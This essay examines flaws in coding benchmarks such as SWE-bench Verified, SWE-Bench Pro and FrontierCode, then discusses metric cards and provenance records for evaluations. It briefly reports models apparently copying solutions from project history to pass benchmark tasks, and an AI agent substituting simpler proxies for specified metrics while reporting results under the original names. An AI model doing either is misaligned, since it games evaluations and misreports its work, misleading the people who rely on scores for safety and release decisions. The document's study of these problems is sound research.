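OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires the function to warn users that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words the developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. A model would fail the test if it made the setting work or wrote a sensible warning in its own words.

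OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for descriptions that were too vague and tests that would reject valid solutions. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on both problems. OpenAI discarded a task if any one of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either problem, or if somebody reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many of the hardest as it could and chose the rest at random to make a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified.

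With the best scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks. The developers had no rating scale for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong fixes, and could mention it only in a field for other comments.

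### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the tasks that models were still failing. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers then reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks:

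| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from the project pylint has narrow tests. The task, described in an issue, is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, read Python type hints. If a programmer has marked a variable as text, the diagram should show this. The original developer wrote a new function to do this and named it "get_annotation". The hidden tests import the function by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a model puts the same logic in a function called "read_type_hint", the diagram is correct, but Python stops with an import error while loading the test file.

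A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. The function nthroot_mod(*a*, *n*, *p*) looks for every number *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses a solution when *a* is divisible by *p*. For example, with *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, the remainder is 0, so *x* = 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues with the same function and extended it to values of *p* that are not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, but the model is given only the one about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

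The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, whose tests accept the fixes that o3 tends to write but may reject others. A model can still pass a flawed task by guessing the missing detail or by remembering it from training, though memorization is a separate fault of the benchmark.

### Wrong fixes that pass

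*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for incorrect patches that pass the original tests. The researchers had GPT-5 write additional tests for parts of the code that the original tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed, along with further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

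One example is a request to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The new method accepts only text, so the original developer's fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that omit the conversion pass it. They would fail on a password entered as a number.

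It is debatable whether this makes the 25 patches wrong. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so their new test could be too wide. They inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the original fix, and they revised or removed the offending parts. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so most of the errors were substantive. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on Verified in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

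### What maintainers would merge

A patch can also resolve the issue and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the code. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the hidden tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI model had written each patch.

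The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in taste, a project's standards can change, and the maintainers had to work without the automated checks they normally rely on. METR therefore treated 68% as the score of a perfect contributor and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

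METR reported an average gap between the tests and the maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These two gaps are enough to work out the average rates:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones. Its baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

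The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or it was poor in quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two contradict the claim that a model resolved the issue without damaging anything. The 24-point gap therefore includes both errors in the tests and requirements that the tests were never meant to check. For newer Claude models, a larger share of rejections were for quality and a smaller share were for failing the tests, while GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Claude models.

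METR cautioned that the result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a review. METR thought that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study covered only three of the 12 projects, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. METR also found some evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it included only the models that had been the best at their release.

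### How often tests reject good fixes

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found an acceptable patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. This seems hard to reconcile with the 59.4% that OpenAI had reported a month earlier.

Most of the difference comes from how the two groups chose their samples. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of repeated failure. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check. It did not select them for difficulty, but they were not a random sample either. With only 27 issues, one case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, even if METR had chosen the issues at random.

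The two percentages also count different things, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests would reject some correct fixes, while METR's maintainers judged individual patches. Tests that would reject some correct fixes can still correctly reject a bad patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns against confusing tasks with patches in its discussion of Yu and colleagues' work. METR's standard was also stricter, because a patch that worked but was badly written would not have counted as wrongly rejected.

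*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) provides evidence that both figures can be right. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the description and tests of each task, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task when both models answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those that were fine. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%), including 85% of those that none of the top 30 entries had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. The projects in METR's study had about the same rate, with 22 of their 95 tasks flagged.

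Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. In one task, the issue asks pylint to store its data in the standard folder for program data, but the hidden test requires the folder for temporary files. None of the patches from the top 30 entries had passed that test, but all 30 passed the loosened version, which accepted almost any folder with "pylint" in its path.

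That test would also accept a plainly wrong folder, so passing a looser test doesn't prove that a patch is correct. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. The model was also one of the judges, so the fact that it loosened the flagged tests doesn't independently confirm that they were too strict.

METR's 24-point gap is too large if maintainers would have merged some of the patches that failed the tests. About 42% of attempts in its study failed. If one in ten of these had been acceptable, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise by six points and the gap would fall to 18 points.

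Errors in both directions can partly cancel out in a model's total score. Several leaderboard entries appear in both Yu and colleagues' results and Aggarwal and Hu's, which makes it possible to combine the corrections. The table does this for the two entries with the highest original scores in Yu and colleagues' ranking:

| Tests | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
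| Original | 394 tasks (78.8%) | 387 tasks (77.4%) |
| Stricter tests from Yu and colleagues | 311 (62.2%) | 327 (65.4%) |
| Looser tests from Aggarwal and Hu | 439 (87.8%) | 430 (86.0%) |
| Both corrections | 356 (71.2%) | 370 (74.0%) |

The last row adds the tasks gained with the looser tests to those that survived the stricter ones. Its totals are probably too high, because nobody has run the added patches through the stricter tests. After both corrections, each entry's score is within eight points of the original, but the entry that was seven tasks ahead is now 14 behind. The stricter tests reject more of its passing patches than of the other entry's, and the looser tests offset little of this difference.

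### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*) had designed this benchmark at the data company Scale AI, partly to prevent the rejection of correct fixes. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and the original fixes average 107 lines across four files. For each task, people wrote a list of requirements based on the hidden tests. Where the tests depend on particular function or class names, the description includes them. In the pylint example, the description would have specified a function called "get_annotation". People also checked the tests and removed those that were irrelevant or too broad.

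The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a programmer published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register for a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, from the software project flipt, the correct answer fails the tests. The operator "is not one of" should return true for the value 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, but the test passes only if it returns false. The developers had made this mistake in the original code and corrected it after the version that the benchmark uses.

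OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had let through, so both may have missed some broken ones.

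The broken tasks fell into four groups: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and descriptions that are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description, which asks for one space between two pieces of text when the hidden test expects two. The engineers and the pipeline disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers classified as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the pipeline in 4.1%. Such tests are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong when a patch passes.

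In the eight months before the audit, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 solved tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Some of these passes are probably incomplete fixes that passed lenient tests. Others may have come from cheating. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's history. The rise in scores is too large for broken tasks alone to explain, but 80.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of issues the model could resolve.

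OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks in which experienced developers write tasks specifically to test models, rather than taking tasks from old pull requests.

### Benchmarks of whether a patch is fit to merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had released such a benchmark a month earlier. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as measuring whether a maintainer would merge a model's patch. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are "blockers". A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

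The name suggests that maintainers review the patches, as they did for METR, but they only write the criteria in advance. Programs and language models then apply them:

| What a maintainer would consider | What FrontierCode checks |
|---|---|
| Does the patch work? | Hidden tests pass, in some cases after a language model has adapted them to the patch |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | The project's own commands finish without an error |
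| Has the contributor written useful tests? | The model's tests fail on the old code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | The changes stay within set files and size limits |
| Is the code well written? | A language model's rating reaches a threshold |

FrontierCode's proxy for a maintainer's decision is therefore a list of rules the maintainer expected to matter. These rules cover much more than SWE-bench's tests, and the adapted tests address the problem with names like "get_annotation". To find mistakes in the criteria, each task's author also tries to get a wrong solution accepted and a valid alternative rejected. But some of the criteria are weak on their own. A test that fails on the old code might fail for an irrelevant reason, and a language model's opinion of code quality needs checking against human judgment, like any other automated judge's.

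One of Cognition's examples shows how strict a blocker can be. A C++ task asks for a function, LOG_WARNING, to handle all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, but the patch fails because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed where LOG_WARNING prints. A maintainer might well raise this reasonable objection, but another might merge the patch or ask for a small correction. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, and a fixed set of criteria hides this kind of disagreement.

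Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on October 27, with 43% more blockers and tasks from 55% more projects. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. On the previous version, 1.1, they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. The drop reflects harder tasks and stricter grading, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and the new version number makes this clear.

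The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the task doesn't state but that a model can work out from the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the model should fix both. OpenAI's auditors treated tests for unstated requirements as a flaw in SWE-bench. The two positions are compatible if the tests check only requirements that a competent developer could infer. A developer could infer that a second copy of a bug needs fixing, but not the name of a function that doesn't exist yet. Cognition leaves it to the maintainers and its own reviewers to judge which requirements are fair to expect.

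In 80% of the new version's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Cognition's reviewers often found cases that the merged code didn't handle, and in one project an AI agent found a security hole. Code can therefore be good enough for people to merge and still be incorrect.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the criteria work, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other benchmarks, but elsewhere in the same announcement the figure covers only wrong patches accepted, and the comparison is with SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the earlier version, rates the benchmark "Not enough info", and Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Cognition could test its proxy directly by having maintainers review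 a sample of the graded patches blind, as METR did.

### Scores as evidence for safety decisions

OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to assess safety as well as to advertise its models. Its Preparedness Framework is a policy for tracking whether models are becoming capable of causing catastrophic harm. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to judge whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for autonomy, since a model that can do software engineering alone can do many other things without supervision. In its July 2026 audit, OpenAI wrote that accurate measurement matters for its safety and release decisions, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

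A company that buys a coding agent is harmed most by a score that is too high, because it will trust patches that don't work. For a safety team, a score that is too low is more dangerous, because a model could cross a risk threshold unnoticed. Suppose a developer required extra safeguards for any model that solved 75% of Verified. TRAE's entry would need them under the original tests (78.8%) and the looser ones (87.8%), but not under the stricter ones (62.2%) or with both corrections (71.2%). OpenAI doesn't rely on a single score like this, but a faulty score is still misleading when it is one of several.

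The scaffold can make an even larger difference. OpenAI noted in 2024 that on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. A safety estimate has to allow for the best scaffold someone might build after the model's release.

Grading a patch on whether a maintainer would merge it doesn't solve this problem, because that isn't a measure of whether the code works. It suits a project that wants to know how much work its reviewers will have. A safety team mainly needs to know whether the code works, since badly organized code can still do what its author intended, including something harmful. Claude Opus 4.8's patch for the warnings scored zero on FrontierCode, although the program printed every warning correctly.

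## Metric cards and provenance records

People found most of the errors described so far by comparing a number's definition with the code or data behind it, often years after the number came into use. Two kinds of document make that comparison easier. A metric card is a structured description of what a metric measures, how the code computes it and where it misleads. A provenance record lists the data, code version and settings used to produce one reported number.

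A metric card can reveal a vague definition or a weak proxy, because its writer has to name the proxy for each component. A provenance record can reveal that two numbers with the same name came from different programs, or that somebody changed a filter from one month to the next. SacreBLEU's signature is a one-line provenance record. Finding code that contradicts its definition generally requires comparing the card's description of what the code should do with the provenance record of what it did.

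### Hugging Face's metric cards

Hugging Face released Evaluate, a library of more than 50 metrics, in 2022. A researcher loads a metric by name and gets the code from a repository that keeps past versions. Each metric has a card. Von Werra, Tunstall and colleagues (2022) write in *Evaluate & Evaluation on the Hub* that the cards should teach people what a metric covers and how to interpret it, and encourage better habits, such as using SacreBLEU instead of the more variable BLEU.

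The template's instructions are still visible in Hugging Face's *Metric Card for M2*, because the metric's creator published it without filling in the card. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for BLEU* is a completed example:

| Field | What the writer should provide | Entry for BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A brief overview and the usual tasks | Similarity between a machine translation and a professional one |
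| How to use, and inputs | A simple example, and every setting with its default | WMT's standard tokenization, runs of up to four words, no smoothing |
| Output values | The range, and which values are good | 0 to 1, with higher scores for more similar texts |
| Values from popular papers | Published scores | 0.284 for the 2017 transformer paper, English to German |
| Examples | Typical and unusual cases | Three short examples |
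| Limitations and bias | Known weaknesses | Compares words and not meaning, and gives different scores under different settings |
| Citation and references | Where the metric comes from | The 2002 paper and the TensorFlow program that the code uses |

This card would have helped many of the researchers who compared BLEU scores from different programs. It names the default tokenization and warns that scores with different or unknown settings aren't comparable. But the template has no separate field for the construct, so a writer can describe the calculation without mentioning what it is meant to measure. It also has no field for the date someone last checked the card against the code.

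The BLEU card needs such a comparison. BLEU pools the matches from all sentences before computing a score, but the card says that the program scores each sentence separately and that "those scores are then averaged over the whole corpus". The card's own example shows the pooling. It has two translations that match their references perfectly, one of four words and one of three. A three-word sentence contains no run of four words, so by itself it would score zero or have no score at all. Yet the program returns one set of four precisions for both sentences together and a perfect overall score. The card also describes those four precisions as a geometric mean, which would be a single number.

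Other cards document their differences from earlier code well. In Hugging Face's *Metrics*, the entry for SARI, a score for simplified text, lists two differences between its code and the original. The new code counts 0/0 as 1, and it fixes what its writer believes is a bug. A reader who gets a different SARI score elsewhere can check these two differences first.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

Evaluate's template doesn't distinguish metrics that a program computes alone from those that depend on people's judgments. The card in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) has a required field for this distinction. It covers metrics for explainable AI (XAI), which tries to show why a model produced a given output. Gipiškis and Kurasova examined eleven surveys of XAI metrics and found five recurring gaps. Papers fail to name the property a metric targets, leave out the conditions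 under which results hold, seldom test how stable the metric is, rarely discuss disagreements with other metrics, and often provide no code. Gipiškis and Kurasova don't report how common each gap is.

Their card has 12 fields in four parts:

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, target properties, grounding level |
| Scope and context | Evaluation context, assumptions |
| Implementation and validation | Whether code is available, validation evidence, gaming risk, known failure cases |
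| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, what to do when they disagree, limitations |

The grounding level is the kind of evidence a metric rests on. A functionally grounded metric uses a proxy task that a program can run, a human-grounded metric uses a study of ordinary users, and an application-grounded metric uses experts in the setting where the system will operate. Recall on hidden film ratings is functionally grounded, and the MovieLens survey on serendipity is human-grounded. METR's study, in which maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for their own projects, is close to application-grounded. Declaring the level is supposed to stop researchers from drawing conclusions about people from a purely technical score.

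The gaming risk field is also unusual because it requires the writer to explain how a method could score well without improving the property the metric is meant to measure. If Facebook's staff had filled it in for the meaningful social interactions metric, they would have had to consider posts that provoke arguments.

Gipiškis and Kurasova include a completed card for a metric called deletion AUC. To test an explanation of why a model recognized a picture, a program removes the supposedly most important parts first and records how the model's confidence changes. The metric is the area under that confidence curve. The card warns that a method could exploit the metric by selecting parts whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, so that confidence collapses for the wrong reason. The warning is useful, but the card describes such a method's score as "high". An early collapse makes the area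 small, which is the good result in the usual version of the metric.

The template makes this mistake easy because, unlike Evaluate's, it has no field for a metric's range or for whether higher or lower values are better. It also lacks fields for the formula and the code's version. The implementation field records only whether code exists and where it is, so someone could complete it by linking to code that contradicts the definition.

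### From an event to a reported number

A provenance record covers what these cards leave out. The welcome rate, the video service's click-based measure of whether users were glad to get its recommendations, shows what such a record contains. Suppose the dashboard reports 30% for one day:

| Step | What the record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw events | Which log, and which dates | 1,250 recommendations and 365 clicks |
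| Filter | The rule that removes employees' test accounts | 1,000 recommendations and 320 clicks |
| Join | The rule that matches a click to a recommendation of the same video to the same user within 24 hours | 300 matched clicks |
| Formula | Matched clicks divided by recommendations | 300/1,000 |
| Version | An identifier for the exact code, and the time of the run | Version 41 |
| Reported number | The value and where it appeared | 30% |

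An engineer now shortens the matching window from 24 hours to one hour in version 42, and only 240 clicks match. The dashboard figure falls to 24%, although the metric's name, description and formula and the users' behavior haven't changed. A reader who has only the dashboard would probably conclude that the recommendations had become worse. With both records, the reader can see that the results agree until the join, and can run version 42 on older data to make the series comparable.

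Even if every row in the record's table is accurate and complete, the record doesn't show how well clicks measure gladness.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for such records, in 2013. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as the log, the filtered table or the number 30%. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as the join. An agent is a person, organization or program responsible for an activity. PROV links each entity to the activity that generated it, and each activity to the entities it used and the agents responsible for it. A reader can start at the 30% and follow the links back through the division, the join and the filter to the original log.

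Lyft's central metric store keeps the written description of "rides_completed" beside its code. Applications take the metric from this shared entry, so two teams are less likely to write different programs for the same name, as teams at Uber did for completed trips. The store helps only with numbers that people take from it. To trace a figure in an old presentation, someone also needs to know which version of the entry and what data produced it.

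### Workflow Cards

Full provenance records can be difficult to use because, as *Workflow Cards* (2026) notes, they are usually graphs or database entries that readers need special tools to search. The paper proposes a card that summarizes a single run in a form both people and language models can read. The card starts with a plain description, followed by the run's identifier, start and end times, outcome and exact code version. It also covers the hardware and software, each stage of the work, and the files needed to reproduce or interpret the result. A tilde marks any value the system did not capture. The card doesn't change after the run, unlike a metric card, which someone has to keep up to date.

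To test the format, the researchers had two language models answer 17 questions about a climate-forecasting workflow. The answers were rated about 0.45 out of 1 on average when the models had to search a provenance database, and 0.87 when they had a Workflow Card made from the same records. This is good evidence that a summary is easier for such models to use. But the test covered only one workflow, and the same two models wrote and rated the answers, although one human rater broadly agreed with their ratings.

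In another test, on five fine-tuned models, removing the Workflow Card from a set of documents lowered the average rating from 0.611 to 0.265. No real Workflow Cards existed for these models, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent the run details. The test therefore shows that the template has room for information that other cards lack, but not that real cards would contain it.

The paper's example card also shows how an author can leave out the most important field, the code repository. The entry is required, but the card lists it and the code version as "private", so nobody outside the project can check the description against the program.

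Even so, the recorded details give some reason to question the description, which presents the run as a week-long forecast using a fine-tuned version of DLESyM, a deep-learning model of the Earth system. The forecast took 0.08 seconds, and the model file is 1,965 bytes, enough for fewer than 500 numbers at the usual four bytes each. A file that size is far too small for a global climate model, so the run presumably used a small stand-in, which the description doesn't mention.

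### A card for Facebook's average viewing time

The advantage of combining a definition with a record of the computation is clearest in a case where the answer is known. In August 2016, someone at Facebook with access to the code could have filled in this card for average viewing time:

| Component | Definition | Field used | Proxy or direct | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time watched | Combined watching time of everyone who played the video | Playing time from all plays, including those under three seconds | Proxy, since a video can play while nobody watches | August 2016 |
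| Number of people | Everyone who played the video | People who watched for at least three seconds | Direct count, but of a different group | August 2016 |

The row for the number of people shows the error, because its definition and field describe different groups. The row for time watched shows a weakness that remained after Facebook corrected the metric.

A provenance record alone would not have been enough to reveal the mismatch. In the earlier example of 1,000 plays, it would have shown 12,400 seconds divided by 600 people, which is what the code did. A reader would also have to know that the definition calls for 1,000 to see that 600 is wrong. A card would have failed too if its writer had copied the definition into the "field used" column instead of reading the code.

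The "last checked" date in the last column may matter as much as the fields. If the error began months after the metric's launch, as the advertisers who sued Facebook concluded, a card written at launch would have listed the correct field for both components and wrongly reassured anyone who consulted it in 2016. Readers would recognize a date of May 2014 as a warning only if they also knew that the code had changed since. A central store could help by marking a row as unchecked whenever somebody edits the code behind it.

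A metric card for meaningful social interactions would have needed a row for "meaningful", with comments and emoji reactions listed under "field used" and labeled "proxy". Readers could then have seen that the company was guessing that these responses indicated meaningful interactions.

### Croissant Tasks

People write most cards in ordinary language, so software can't easily compare them with a program. Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Tasks*, propose a file format that describes an evaluation in a form software can read. The format has six main properties:

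| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Input | The data that the task uses |
| Output | The data that the task produces |
| Implementation | The model or code that performs the task |
| Execution | The computing environment and resources |
| Evaluation | The metrics and their values |
| Subtask | Smaller tasks within the main one |

A benchmark's creator publishes a "problem" file that leaves some properties open, and a researcher who tests a model publishes a "solution" file that fills them in. Together, the two files serve partly as a metric card and partly as a provenance record. Software can check that a solution supplies everything the problem requires.

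How much this settles depends on how detailed the problem file is. In the paper's simplified example for MMLU, the output must be a letter from A to D and the metric is "Accuracy". The Berkeley and Stanford programs for MMLU could both satisfy that description, although they determine a model's answer in different ways.

Benjelloun and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could write a working evaluation from such a file, without the original code. They used five recent benchmarks and compared the results with those of an agent that had only the research paper. For four benchmarks, the agents implemented every metric correctly either way. The exception was NOVA, which tests whether models can find and describe rare abnormalities in brain scans. Working from the paper, the agent (Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's coding tool Antigravity) implemented 7 of 14 metrics as the paper specified. Human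 experts found these faults in the other seven:

- One metric was a different kind of score from the average precision that the paper called for.
- One used the wrong threshold for how closely a predicted location had to match the real one.
- One replaced standard accuracy with another formula.
- Two used Gemini instead of GPT-4o to decide whether diagnoses matched.
- Two pooled the keywords from all the scans before comparing them.

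The pooling error can be large. If one scan shows a tumor and another a hemorrhage, and the model describes each as the other, it uses none of the right keywords for either scan. But the keywords pooled from both descriptions match the correct ones, so the pooled score is perfect. For keywords about the type of scan, the pooled version gave 92%, compared with the paper's 60%, although the agent had also used a newer model than the paper.

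The result is a case of operationalization drift in agent-written code. Benjelloun and colleagues report that the agent sometimes replaced complex calculations with simpler proxies, whether it worked from the paper or the file. Each faulty program produced a number under the metric's original name.

With the Croissant file alone, the agent implemented 12 of the 14 metrics correctly, according to the paper. The improvement is probably smaller than this suggests. The paper lists three faulty metrics, which would leave 11. A person also explained to the agent exactly how to compute some of the metrics after its first attempts failed. The instructions for using the file also included a warning not to use proxies without permission, which the instructions for using the paper lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the file from the effect of the warning.

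Some of the correctly implemented metrics still gave results very different from the published ones. The experts accepted the agent's code for one score in both conditions, yet the score was 89% and 87%, compared with 5.3% in the original paper. Benjelloun and colleagues suggest that the change of model, a fault in the original program or an unclear description could be responsible, but it is hard to tell which without the original program's provenance record.

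Following a record exactly can also produce a worse match with the published score. For CoRe, a test of reasoning about code, the agent with the paper copied the paper's limit on answer length. Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently used up that limit with hidden reasoning, and 15 of its 489 answers were invalid. The agent with the Croissant file didn't have this setting, because the program that made the file had missed it, and its run had no invalid answers. That run scored 94.6%, close to the published 92.5%, while the other agent's run scored 80.2%.

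### What published evaluations leave out

*Evaluation Cards* argues that AI developers have never widely adopted documents that they have to complete by hand. The researchers instead built software that assembles a card for each published result from existing sources: databases of evaluation runs, catalogs of models, and benchmark descriptions that a language model extracted from papers. They chose the cards' fields after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice.

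Each card traces a score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. The card also gives four kinds of warning, but doesn't grade the evaluation. The warnings cover whether settings needed to repeat the test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether results from different setups or organizations disagree.

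The researchers applied this system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. *Evaluation Cards* reports that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both developers and independent evaluators, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while independent evaluators supplied 16.6% on average.

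For an ordinary benchmark, the basic check covers only these two settings. A result can pass even if nobody reported which program produced it, although the choice of program can change a score considerably. The 3.5% of results that passed may therefore still be impossible to reproduce.

The median benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields that the researchers looked for (10.7%). This figure is partly due to gaps in their own data collection. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplied many of the fields, so a card could lack information that was in the benchmark's paper.

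Checks of reported results were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a result. Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold for 7.2% of the remaining pairs, and in 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organization. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, which matters for small tests such as GPQA Diamond.

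### Empty and mistaken cards

Metric cards that users contribute to Evaluate are often unfinished. Von Werra and colleagues explain that anyone can add a metric without waiting for review or approval. Of the first 49 contributed metrics in Hugging Face's list, 11 have the description "TODO: add a description here" and three have no description. Names such as "execution_accuracy" and "relation_extraction" roughly indicate the purpose, but not what the code counts.

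A completed description can be worse than an empty one if it is wrong. The entry for "NED", which measures the difference between two pieces of text, describes 0 as identical and 1 as completely different. The formula below it subtracts the normalized difference from 1, so identical texts score 1. If the code follows the formula, someone who relies on the description would choose the worst system instead of the best. Other users have copied descriptions from existing metrics. Four of them published versions of ROUGE with the same text as the official entry, so readers can't tell from the text whether the code was changed.

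Studies of model cards, which describe a model rather than a metric, find a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered evaluation metrics. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that also found descriptions of limitations and evaluation procedures lacking. The research it cites also found a gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance independent users got.

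The missing parts tend to be the ones that require judgment. In a user study described in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, people found the section on bias, risks and limitations the hardest to write, even though readers looked at it second. Organizations may also give their staff little reason to do this work, according to research cited in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). A company has an obvious reason to publish a good score, but its staff may see only extra work and possible embarrassment in explaining how the score could mislead.

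Automation helps most with the easier fields. Software can record a code version or a temperature automatically, but a person still has to decide whether a click is good evidence that a user was satisfied. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model could fill in a metric's name and the link to its code, while the metric's creators write about its target properties, gaming risk and failures. They also propose that conferences ask reviewers to check for a card, which would give researchers a reason to write one.

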